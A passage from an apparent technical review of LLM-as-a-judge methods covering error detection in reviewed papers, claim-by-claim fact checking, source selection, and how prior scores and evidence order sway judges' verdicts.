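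Fang and colleagues tested error detection on 115 papers, each with three altered versions. One exaggerates a finding, another changes a result so that it contradicts the conclusion, and the third changes a conclusion so that it no longer fits the result. ProReviewer's final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The best competing system, AI-Scientist-v2's reviewer, mentioned 21%. It reads the full paper in each call and used a 397-billion-parameter model.

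| System | Exaggerated findings | Changed results | Changed conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, 397 billion parameters | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| ReviewRL, 8 billion parameters | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |

Most of ProReviewer's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 comes from detecting exaggerated findings, and the two systems tied on detecting changed conclusions. They differ in size and training as well as reading method, so ReviewRL is the better comparison. ReviewRL used the same base model, training stages and rewards as ProReviewer but scored ten points lower, which suggests that ProReviewer's way of reading helps. The lead could also come from extra compute, because ProReviewer uses about 135,000 tokens per paper. Fang and colleagues compared systems at equal token budgets only on general review quality, and ProReviewer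 stayed ahead.

To find out why ProReviewer missed so many errors, Fang and colleagues examined 50 misses of each kind. In 44% of the misses involving changed conclusions, ProReviewer had already recorded the inconsistency in its log but gave priority to other weaknesses in its final review. In one case, it marked a conclusion as overstated in the log but criticized only missing baselines and limited experiments in the review.

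The model reported 27% of the changed conclusions in its review and missed 73%. If 44% of those misses were in its log, they account for another 32% of all changed conclusions. By this rough estimate, the model noticed about 59% and reported fewer than half of those. The estimate rests on only 50 misses, but the review clearly omitted a large share of what the model had logged.

The model missed changed results for a different reason. In about half of these misses, it did not compare the altered value with the corresponding table or figure, though it could have opened the table at any time, and it recorded the paper's claim of improvement as supported. The exaggerated findings that were hardest to catch reversed cause and effect. The model mentioned only 3 of the 12 such cases in the sample, and those only vaguely, perhaps because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible in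 a paper about A and B.

An evaluator could recover some of the lost errors by reporting every claim that the log marks as weak or invalid, but it would also repeat the log's mistakes. Human reviewers checked 172 entries cited in ProReviewer's reviews and found that 13% misrepresented the paper, in some cases because the model had read a number from the wrong row of a table. Checking each entry against the original passage before reporting it should remove many of these mistakes.

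### Missing context or missing attention

The judge sometimes lacks the evidence it needs, most clearly for citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers, found 47% of these errors, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned more of that field's literature.

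However, models may not use the evidence available to them. Claude Code could download the cited papers too, but never did so in the astrophysics tests, even with the long prompt. Alharbi included nine errors that could be found only by checking a figure, but neither model reliably checked any of them, even when it had the image. Half the reviews written without images described figures that the model had never received.

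When two statements in the same paper conflict, a judge given the whole paper has both of them, so lack of access can't explain a miss. Zubeldia and colleagues and Alharbi both improved detection by using better instructions to change what the judge looked for, without adding anything to the paper. This suggests that the problem is often attention, broadly defined to include deciding what to check and what to report. Neither experiment shows whether the judge noticed more contradictions or reported more of those it had noticed. ProReviewer's logs suggest that the second effect can be substantial, at least in a small model writing an ordinary review.

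To keep the FLAWS benchmark of planted errors hard, Xi and colleagues had the model that planted each error look for it in the altered paper, and they discarded the error if the model found it. This removed so many errors that even the best judge's 39% recall partly reflects the selection. But when GPT-5 later searched the finished papers, it found 31% of its own planted errors, all of which it had missed in the earlier check. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23% of its own.

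Those errors can't all have been beyond the models' ability. Some of the gain may come from easier grading, since the later test accepted a match by either of two methods and the earlier one used only one. The models also read the source files in the earlier test and PDFs in the later one. Even so, if a judge misses an error once, that is weak evidence that it can't detect the error.

FLAWS is less informative about contradictions. The model that inserted the errors could edit several passages to keep the altered paper coherent, which may remove the conflict that a cross-section check would find. Judges also had only to locate the error, not explain it, so they could get credit for quoting the right passage for the wrong reason.

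In papers of up to about 20 pages, the judge probably misses most contradictions because it doesn't check for them or doesn't report them. An evaluator should therefore keep the full text in view and check specifically whether the numbers, methods and conclusions agree. Longer documents may be different, but none of these studies tested the same contradictions in both short and very long papers.

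## Grading an answer claim by claim against its source

A summary, or a chatbot's answer to a factual question, has to agree with an outside source, such as a news article or an encyclopedia. Evaluators often have the judge check such an answer one claim at a time. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version that many later systems build on.

A model first breaks the answer into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a trusted source, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is

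FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer,

averaged over all the answers. Min and colleagues used biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts each and scored 58% when people did the checking. A sentence would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Automatic grading depends heavily on retrieval. Human checkers found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an older model. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% when it judged the same facts from memory and 47.6% when it was given retrieved passages. A grader's average can also be accurate when its individual verdicts are not. A smaller model was worse than ChatGPT with retrieval at judging individual facts, but its average was often closer to the human figure because its mistakes went both ways and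 partly cancelled out. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which pushed its average up.

FActScore splits the output so that each question covers one fact, and gives the judge only the passages retrieved for that fact. An evaluator can use either step without the other, and the two steps miss different errors.

### True claims in a misleading answer

Suppose a hospital's records contain four sentences:

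1. On 1 March, the hospital shortened its night shifts.
2. During March, the nurses' average sleep rose from 6.2 to 6.8 hours a night.
3. In April, the hospital gave the nurses a sleep-tracking app.
4. Their average sleep stayed at 6.8 hours.

Suppose a user asks whether a sleep-tracking app helped a hospital's nurses, and the model's answer is, "The hospital gave its nurses a sleep-tracking app. Their average sleep rose from 6.2 to 6.8 hours a night." The records support both claims, so the answer scores 2 out of 2. But it doesn't mention that the nurses' shifts got shorter, and the order of its sentences suggests that the app came before the improvement.

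The table shows which of these problems the judge has the evidence to catch if the evaluator selects only the closest record for each claim (records 2 and 3).

| Answer | Source | Wrong order of events | Missing shift change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | Yes | Yes |
| One claim at a time | Whole | Only if a question covers the link | Only if a question covers omissions |
| Whole | Selected records | Yes, from the dates | No |
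| One claim at a time | Selected records | No | No |

Min and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. FActScore measures precision but not recall, and they warn that it may not suit writing with intentional or implicit deception. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it.

The claims in an answer can also each be true, but of different people. Chiang (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that open models sometimes combine verifiable facts about people with the same name into one false biography. Four such models scored more than 10% lower on a version of FActScore that accounts for this ambiguity than on FActScore itself.

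Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether a judge can detect events told in a misleading order. They had GPT-4o-mini break 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had the model write them up as a new story. The events stayed the same, but the new order implied different causes. When GPT-4o-mini compared whole summaries with the source, it scored the correct summary above the shuffled one 64.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With FActScore, which checks each claim separately, the figure was 50.5%, because splitting the summary removed the order of events, the only evidence of the error.

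Their own method, DoveScore, also splits the text but adds a check on the order of events:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D.

S_E and S_D are the shares of events and of timeless descriptions that the source supports, and α is the proportion of facts that are events. S_O is 1 minus the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. In the hospital example, both facts are events, the source supports both, and the only pair is reversed, so the score is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. With GPT-4o-mini, DoveScore reached 65.3%, slightly above the whole-text judge. An evaluator can therefore split an answer into claims without losing the links between them, but it has to check those links separately. DoveScore would still miss the shorter shifts, because it scores only what the answer includes.

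A claim can also change meaning when a model extracts it. For example, "The app helped nurses who worked days" might become "The app helped nurses". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts lost context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict, a condition evaluators can test. *TriQua* (2026) has the model record qualifiers along with each simple fact. But the survey *SoK* (2026) found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth, and it describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed.

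### Is it the splitting or the longer prompt?

A prompt that asks for a list of claims is usually longer and more detailed than one that asks for a verdict, so any improvement could come from the extra instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four prompts with similar levels of detail. Each time, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer in one call, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. The prompts told it to do one of the following:

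- split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference
- judge the candidate as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting it
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one
- split both.

Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need several answers; and QAMPARI, which has questions that call for lists. Each question came with two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. The other was false in TruthfulQA, while in ASQA and QAMPARI it was correct but incomplete, containing only the first half of the required answers. The table gives the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

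| Dataset | Candidate split | Judged as a whole | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% | 95.5–98.5% | 96.8–98.0% |
| ASQA | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% | 86.8–97.5% | 75.5–90.0% |
| QAMPARI | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 98.3–99.3% |

On ASQA and QAMPARI, every judge did better with the holistic prompt than when it split the candidate. A list of the candidate's claims doesn't include what the candidate left out. One ASQA reference says that construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began on 28 July 1923 and that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate gave only the first date. Opus 4.6 labelled this answer "supported" when it split the candidate, but "partially supported" when it used the holistic prompt or split the reference. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate, 47%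 with the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference.

Splitting the candidate answer into claims did slightly better than the holistic prompt on TruthfulQA, and the advantage was clear for Gemini Flash Lite and a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The false answers in TruthfulQA contradict the reference, so checking each claim against it is likely to expose them.

The length of the judge's output doesn't explain these results. Splitting the candidate used more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA and did worse, but used fewer on TruthfulQA and did better. Splitting the reference on ASQA used only 8 to 11% more tokens than splitting the candidate, but was 20 to 37 points more accurate. The holistic prompt also stayed ahead on ASQA with the answer limited to 128, 256 or 512 tokens.

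Only the holistic prompt mentioned completeness, so Zhang also tried a candidate-splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with this prompt, compared with 88 to 94% with three versions of the holistic prompt.

A further control suggests that the form the judge fills in may matter as much as the instruction to split. Zhang gave the judge the holistic instructions but had it return lists of supported and unsupported claims. Opus 4.6 scored 80%, close to its 78% with splitting and below its 88% with the ordinary holistic form, which has a field for missing points. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, scoring 62% in the control, 58% with splitting and 72% with the ordinary holistic form. Each gap is only a few answers, but a field for omissions is easy to try.

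Zhang's labels favour splitting the reference, because each incomplete ASQA answer was constructed to lack half of the reference's answers. When Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers seemed acceptable. One answered the question by giving the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, but omitted the date Congress passed it. Under the hand labels, splitting the candidate came first for all three judges and splitting the reference came last, though splitting the candidate led the holistic prompt by only one or two answers. In another test, with 100 answers written by models, judges that split the reference called most of the full answers incomplete. Before choosing what to split, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether a correct answer may leave out part of the reference.

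The study used short texts and put all the claims in a single call. It doesn't show whether a separate call for each claim would help, as a separate call for each sentence did with long translations.

### Changing only what the judge sees

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims with and without the source document, using the same instructions each time. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, even though the judges' prices differ by a factor of at least ten.

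The judge may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues tested 166 answers from RAGTruth, a set of answers whose errors people have marked. They gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Recall fell from 0.927 to 0.908, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

The 98% is weak evidence that the selected sentences helped the judge find errors, because its recall was still 0.870, or 94% of the original, when it received the source without them. Its false complaints, however, nearly tripled. A judge that lacks the evidence can keep its recall high by objecting to almost everything. In a related test, giving the judge the source for a different question, rather than no source, raised recall from 0.607 to 0.761 but also raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. So the selected sentences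 mainly helped the judge recognise which claims were correct.

Irrelevant material did less damage when the right source was also present. Adding 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents lowered recall from 0.923 to 0.903, 0.887 and 0.873. Documents about other subjects are probably easier to ignore than nearby passages about the same subject, so the loss could be larger within one long report. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a point.

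A correct answer is not always a good substitute for the source. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 when it saw only the summary it was grading and 0.769 when it also saw the article, but it fell to 0.618 when a summary written by a person was added to the article. Two good summaries can select different facts, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the human summary as errors. On questions with one correct answer, the judge did better with the reference answer (0.919) than with the source (0.852). A checklist made from a reference likewise suits questions with one correct answer better than summaries.

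False complaints do harm when a system acts on them. In one experiment, models revised their responses to address the judge's objections, and a program checked whether the responses met the user's requirements, such as formatting rules. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the models revised them in response to a judge that saw only the response. They met 88% when the judge also saw the instructions, and 87% when the models were simply told to revise.

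Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The 11% test missed its threshold because false complaints rose. They had also predicted that ten irrelevant documents would remove at least half the benefit of the source, but 85% of the benefit remained. The predictions were stored in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written.

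The RAGTruth recall figures also depend on the small model used to match the judge's complaints to marked errors. In one comparison, giving the judge the source raised recall by 26 points when this model did the matching, but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter rule based on quotations. The LLM-AggreFact results are stronger evidence because they compare the judge's verdict directly with human labels.

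### Selecting the source before judging

In *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs*, Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023) shortened the source but did not split the summary. Their method, Extract-then-Evaluate, picks sentences from a long document up to a set limit, restores their original order and gives them to the judge with the summary. One extractor takes the opening of the document. The others select sentences that match the summary in wording or meaning, or that support or contradict it.

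GPT-4 graded summaries of scientific papers, government reports and stories. In all six comparisons, its scores agreed more closely with human ratings when it was given the best extract from the source instead of the full document. For the faithfulness of story summaries, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.85 and the cost per summary fell from $0.14 to $0.04. Extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens generally worked best.

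These gains are probably overstated. Wu and colleagues tried several extractors at eight lengths and reported the best combination for each comparison, and the story set had only 40 summaries. GPT-4 also had an 8,000-token limit, so the "full document" often left out the end of government reports, which averaged 8,553 tokens. Truncation can't explain the gain on stories, which averaged 4,331 tokens.

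Kumar and colleagues found no such gain with a newer judge. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy was 0.692 with the whole document and 0.680 with the five passages closest to each claim. Giving the judge the document had hardly helped on this task, so the judge may have struggled to use the evidence rather than to find it.

Selecting passages is hardest when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Taking the opening of the source worked fairly well for scientific papers, which state their main points early, but much worse for government reports and stories. Matching passages against the summary avoids this problem but finds only evidence related to what the summary mentions. In the hospital example, it would find the records about the app and the rise in sleep, but it could easily miss the one about shorter shifts, which shares almost no words with the answer.

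Some false claims also have no matching passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts in answers by the search engine Perplexity, and checking seven of them required reading the whole Wikipedia page. One answer said that the actress Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentions this. A judge that sees only a few extracts can't tell whether the evidence is missing from the source or just from the extracts.

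A judge that sees the full source and answer can still miss an omission. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, gave 20 models a source and two answers and asked which was better. In some pairs, both answers were faithful but one left out important content. Across all types of pairs, the best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly and consistently only 55% of the time. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that open models often miss misleading omissions in news previews because they fail to compare the preview with the full story. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to contrast what a reader would infer from the preview and from the full story matched or outperformed a 235-billion-parameter model.

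An evaluator can therefore check an answer's claims against selected passages and use the whole source to look for omissions. To find omissions, the judge could list the source's main points that bear on the question before it reads the answer. This resembles splitting the reference, except that a source usually contains many facts that a good answer should leave out. The judge therefore has to decide which facts matter, whereas FActScore gives them all equal weight. For the question about the app, the list would have to include the shorter night shifts.

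## How earlier verdicts and the order of evidence change later ones

A judge that reads an output in pieces forms an opinion before it has seen everything, and that opinion can affect how it treats the rest. In the psychology paper *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn distinguished two ways of asking people for a judgment. In step-by-step mode, people state their belief after each item of evidence. In end-of-sequence mode, they answer once, after going through all the items. These modes correspond roughly to incremental reveal and whole-context presentation.

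### Four items in two orders

Hogarth and Einhorn's rule for step-by-step mode is

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R].

- S_k is the belief after item k, from 0 to 1, and S_0 is the belief at the start.
- x_k is the kth item, and s(x_k) is how strongly the person thinks it supports or contradicts the claim.
- R is the reference point against which the person compares the item.
- w_k is the weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

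When people judge whether each item supports or contradicts a claim, s(x_k) ranges from −1 to 1 and R is 0. When they estimate a level, such as the quality of a book, R is their current belief, so a chapter worth 70 points lowers a running score of 85.

The weight w_k depends on the current belief, S_(k−1). Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a strong belief falls more after an unfavourable item, and rises less after a favourable one, than a weak belief does. In the simplest case, w_k equals S_(k−1) for an unfavourable item and 1 − S_(k−1) for a favourable one.

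Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.50 that a report is sound, then reads two favourable items of strength 0.4 and two unfavourable items of strength −0.4. The first favourable item raises the belief to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70.

| Order | Start | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable items first | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Unfavourable items first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

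Although the evidence is the same in both orders, the last items determine the result, which is known as recency. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach the same belief in either order, as *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* points out. If each favourable item doubled the odds and each unfavourable one halved them, the reasoner would end at a probability of 0.50 both times.

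With R at 0, order has no effect when all the items point the same way. Each favourable item of strength 0.4, for example, multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.6, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

In end-of-sequence mode, people make a single adjustment for the whole series:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R].

If the reader averages the four strengths, they cancel out and the belief stays at 0.50. But people without a firm starting opinion may use the first item as their anchor and adjust it for the rest. In the example, a favourable first item sets the anchor at 0.70, and the other three, which average −0.13, lower the belief to about 0.61. If the first item is unfavourable, the belief ends at about 0.39. The first item therefore counts most, which is called primacy.

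For short series of simple, conflicting items, the model therefore predicts recency in step-by-step mode and primacy in end-of-sequence mode. If the items are complex, people tend to process each one as it arrives even when they answer only once, so the model predicts recency in both modes. In long series, people respond less and less to new items, which favours primacy.

Experiments support the prediction that later items have more influence when evidence conflicts (a recency effect). *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and that it persisted after training. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people used two pieces of information to classify planes as hostile or commercial, and the results generally agreed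 with the model even after practice with feedback.

A long report or agent log is also complex, so the model doesn't give one clear prediction for judges that read in pieces. Yang and Jin's chapter-by-chapter judges tended to keep their early scores, which looks more like the pattern for long series than like recency.

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* also describes a variant in which the reference point, R, is the minimum strength that people expect of an argument. If R is 0.3, a favourable argument of strength 0.1 lowers belief in the claim it supports. A judge that applies a high reference point to every section might likewise mark a report down for a section that offers only weak evidence.

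### Recording a finding before seeing more

In sequential unmasking, a procedure Krane and colleagues proposed for forensic DNA analysis in 2008, the examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the finding before seeing the suspect's profile, so that the profile can't influence the interpretation. A mixed or degraded sample leaves room for judgment about which signals are real, and an examiner who has seen the suspect's profile knows which reading would produce a match. In a 2015 version by Dror and colleagues, examiners may revise the finding later, within limits, but must document the change.

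There is better evidence that background information sways examiners than that recording a finding first protects them. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that each expert had declared a match years earlier. When told that the prints came from a well-known case of mistaken identification, four of the five changed their conclusion. Dror and Hampikian (2011) sent DNA data from a real case to 17 analysts without the case background. The original analysts had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and 4 found the data inconclusive. Both studies are small, differences between laboratories could explain part of the second result, and neither study tests the effect of recording a finding first.

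In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested the timing of misleading information more directly. They asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and showed them a number clearly too high or too low. On an index where 0 is an estimate equal to this number and 1 is the correct answer, estimates averaged 0.51 when people saw the number before the background information and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards. Showing the number later therefore reduced its influence but didn't remove it. The participants did not write down an estimate before seeing the number, so this experiment doesn't test that part of sequential unmasking either.

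An evaluator can apply the procedure more strictly to a model than a laboratory can to a person, because the model has no memory of an earlier score if a new prompt omits it.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured what happens when the earlier score stays in the prompt. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. Each judge worked under three conditions:

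- It received the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- It was also told that the text was a revision.
- It was told this and given an attempt number and a prior score below 4.

The researchers chose the prior score at random and never changed the text, so the score contained no information about the text's quality. The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d divides the change in the mean by the spread of the scores.

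| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

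The drop in score is statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though for Llama 3.3 70B it is too small to matter much. The drop is also small for code reviews, averaging 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. All the judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be different for current models.

It isn't clear how much of this is anchoring on the number itself. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its mean score was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. Prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9 had much the same effect, so the judge may have reacted mainly to signs that the text had already failed. But on a summary, the same judge's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score. Showing the judge an irrelevant number in the same format would help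 separate these explanations. A test with high prior scores would show whether they can also raise the judge's score.

### Telling the judge to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on the same summary: a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and any mention of revision, and an instruction to analyse each criterion before scoring. The prior score lowered the judge's marks by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the analysis. With the warning, the reduction no longer depended on how high or low the prior score was.

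The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to choose a label. The test used 219 marketing-campaign messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly. Without the warning, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +5 points, so the wrong label could still have a modest effect.

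Seeing a wrong label also made the judge less likely to correct it. On 222 other messages that the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without seeing the old one and 11.3% of the time when it saw it. With the warning, the rates rose to 29.7% and 22.5%, but the judge still did worse when it saw the old label.

The experiment shows that a judge can give weight to a bad score even after a warning, but not that carrying scores forward always makes a judge worse. The prior scores in the experiment were random, so they could only do harm. A judge's real score for the first half of a report contains some information about the report, and moving towards it may make a later judgment more accurate.

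### Verdicts on other items

An evaluator may also run many judgments through one conversation, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts on other items. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared a fresh conversation with one that already contained 5 to 50 verdicts, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, ten times in each condition.

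With earlier verdicts in the conversation, the model's most common answer differed from its fresh-conversation answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes could be due to chance, but repeated answers in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time. The average shift was roughly twice as large on items the model was already uncertain about. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five.

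The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes the overall effect as a move towards "no", but under the paper's formula, the reported values mean that all three kinds of history made "yes" more common. In a separate test on code with two small models, histories of mostly "yes" and mostly "no" also both raised the probability of "yes". The count of changed answers is the same whichever direction is correct.

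Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item. This matters when an evaluator judges longer and longer prefixes of an agent log, because in a single conversation its earlier verdicts accumulate, and most of them are "no error". Sending each prefix in a new prompt, without those verdicts, gives the evaluator all the text so far. Prompt caching still applies to the repeated text.

### Separating the verdict from the facts

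A judge's notes on earlier material usually mix facts with opinions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the two separately. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 borderline requests, such as refund claims, under written policies, and was shown three similar past cases with each request. The researchers changed either the facts of the past cases or their recorded decisions, and kept the request the same. The table shows how often the model approved the request.

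| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, the model approved 55.1% of requests. Changing the decisions recorded in past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by an average of 42 points. But when the model saw only the facts of past cases, its approval rate was 26 points lower with strong cases than with weak ones, perhaps because a borderline request looks worse beside a strong one. The drop was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't simply a correction of excessive leniency.

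These past cases were near-copies of the request. When the cases came from a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points, but the effect of the facts was still 22. A judge that rereads a revised draft also sees a near-copy of earlier material, so an old verdict could strongly affect the new one. The sections of one report differ more from each other, so the contrast between a strong section and an ordinary one may matter more than the recorded verdict, although Yao and colleagues did not test reports.

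One experiment tested whether removing past decisions from the record protects the judge from mistakes in them. In a set of invented policies, a quarter of the stored decisions, chosen at random, were made wrong. The model's decisions shifted 18 points toward the errors when it saw the stored decisions, and 3 points when it saw only the facts. When the wrong decisions were concentrated in the most relevant cases, the shifts were 40 and 17 points. In that harder test, having a model decide the past cases again from their facts reduced the shift to between 5 and 10 points. The models that re-decided the cases made some mistakes of their own, which affected decisions even when the original record was correct.

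### The same evidence in another order

The order of evidence can change a judge's decision even when the judge has seen no earlier verdict. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) had six judges decide whether to approve 98 proposed actions. Each prompt contained all the evidence, and only its order changed. When a judge saw the evidence in two random orders, its decisions differed in 7–47% of pairs, depending on the judge. When it saw the same order twice, they differed in 0–2.8%, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the difference.

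Whole-context presentation also has an order effect. Wu, Guo and Yiu argue that some dependence on order is unavoidable because models process text from left to right. They prove only that some inputs give different results when reordered, and they assume that the output depends on position. Their proof can't show how large the effect is for a given judge, or whether early or late evidence has more influence.

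Models differ in whether evidence has more effect when it comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this by placing one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among otherwise neutral text. Evidence placed first moved the stated belief more in four of the seven set-ups tested and less in two, including Claude Opus 5. Position had no clear effect in GPT-5.6 Sol.

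The form of the question can also change whether a judge favours early or late evidence. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) described pairs of job candidates to GPT-4o, giving both candidates the same three good and three bad traits in different orders. When GPT-4o saw both candidates together, it chose the one with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs. When it rated each candidate separately, it usually gave them equal scores, but it scored the one with the good traits last higher in 23% of pairs and the one with the good traits first higher in only 9.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the example shows that the preferred order can reverse when the protocol changes.

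The order of evidence still matters when it is revealed gradually. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) tested models that updated a prediction as data points arrived. Their final predictions depended on the order of the points, unlike those of a standard statistical method.

Adding guidance to the prompt may reduce order effects, but the content of the guidance may not be the reason. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a sham addition to the prompt cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in one model and from 26.7 to 11.7 in another. An evaluator testing whether a new instruction reduces order effects should therefore also test a meaningless one of about the same length.

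### A defendant's statement

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) measured how often one more piece of evidence changes a verdict. Twenty models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. They decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant expressed remorse, appealed for sympathy or justified the act. The severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68–86% of comparisons, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average, in some cases because the simulated juror took remorse as an admission of guilt.

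Wu compares this stability with research on human jurors, who often make up their minds early. But the simulated jurors made each decision from a separate prompt, so they had no first impression or earlier verdict to revise. The result shows that the statement usually had too little influence to change the verdict, not that the models resist late evidence. Some of the changes may also be variation between runs, because Wu doesn't report how often the same prompt produced different verdicts.

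To test incremental reveal, researchers would ask half the jurors for a verdict both before and after the statement, and the other half only after it. If the statement had less effect on the final verdicts of the first group, the difference would measure the influence of the earlier verdict.

### Which answer comes first

When a judge compares two answers in one prompt, their order also affects its verdict, as the inconsistent verdicts on LongJudgeBench's medical reviews showed. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first picks the other one when the evaluator swaps them.

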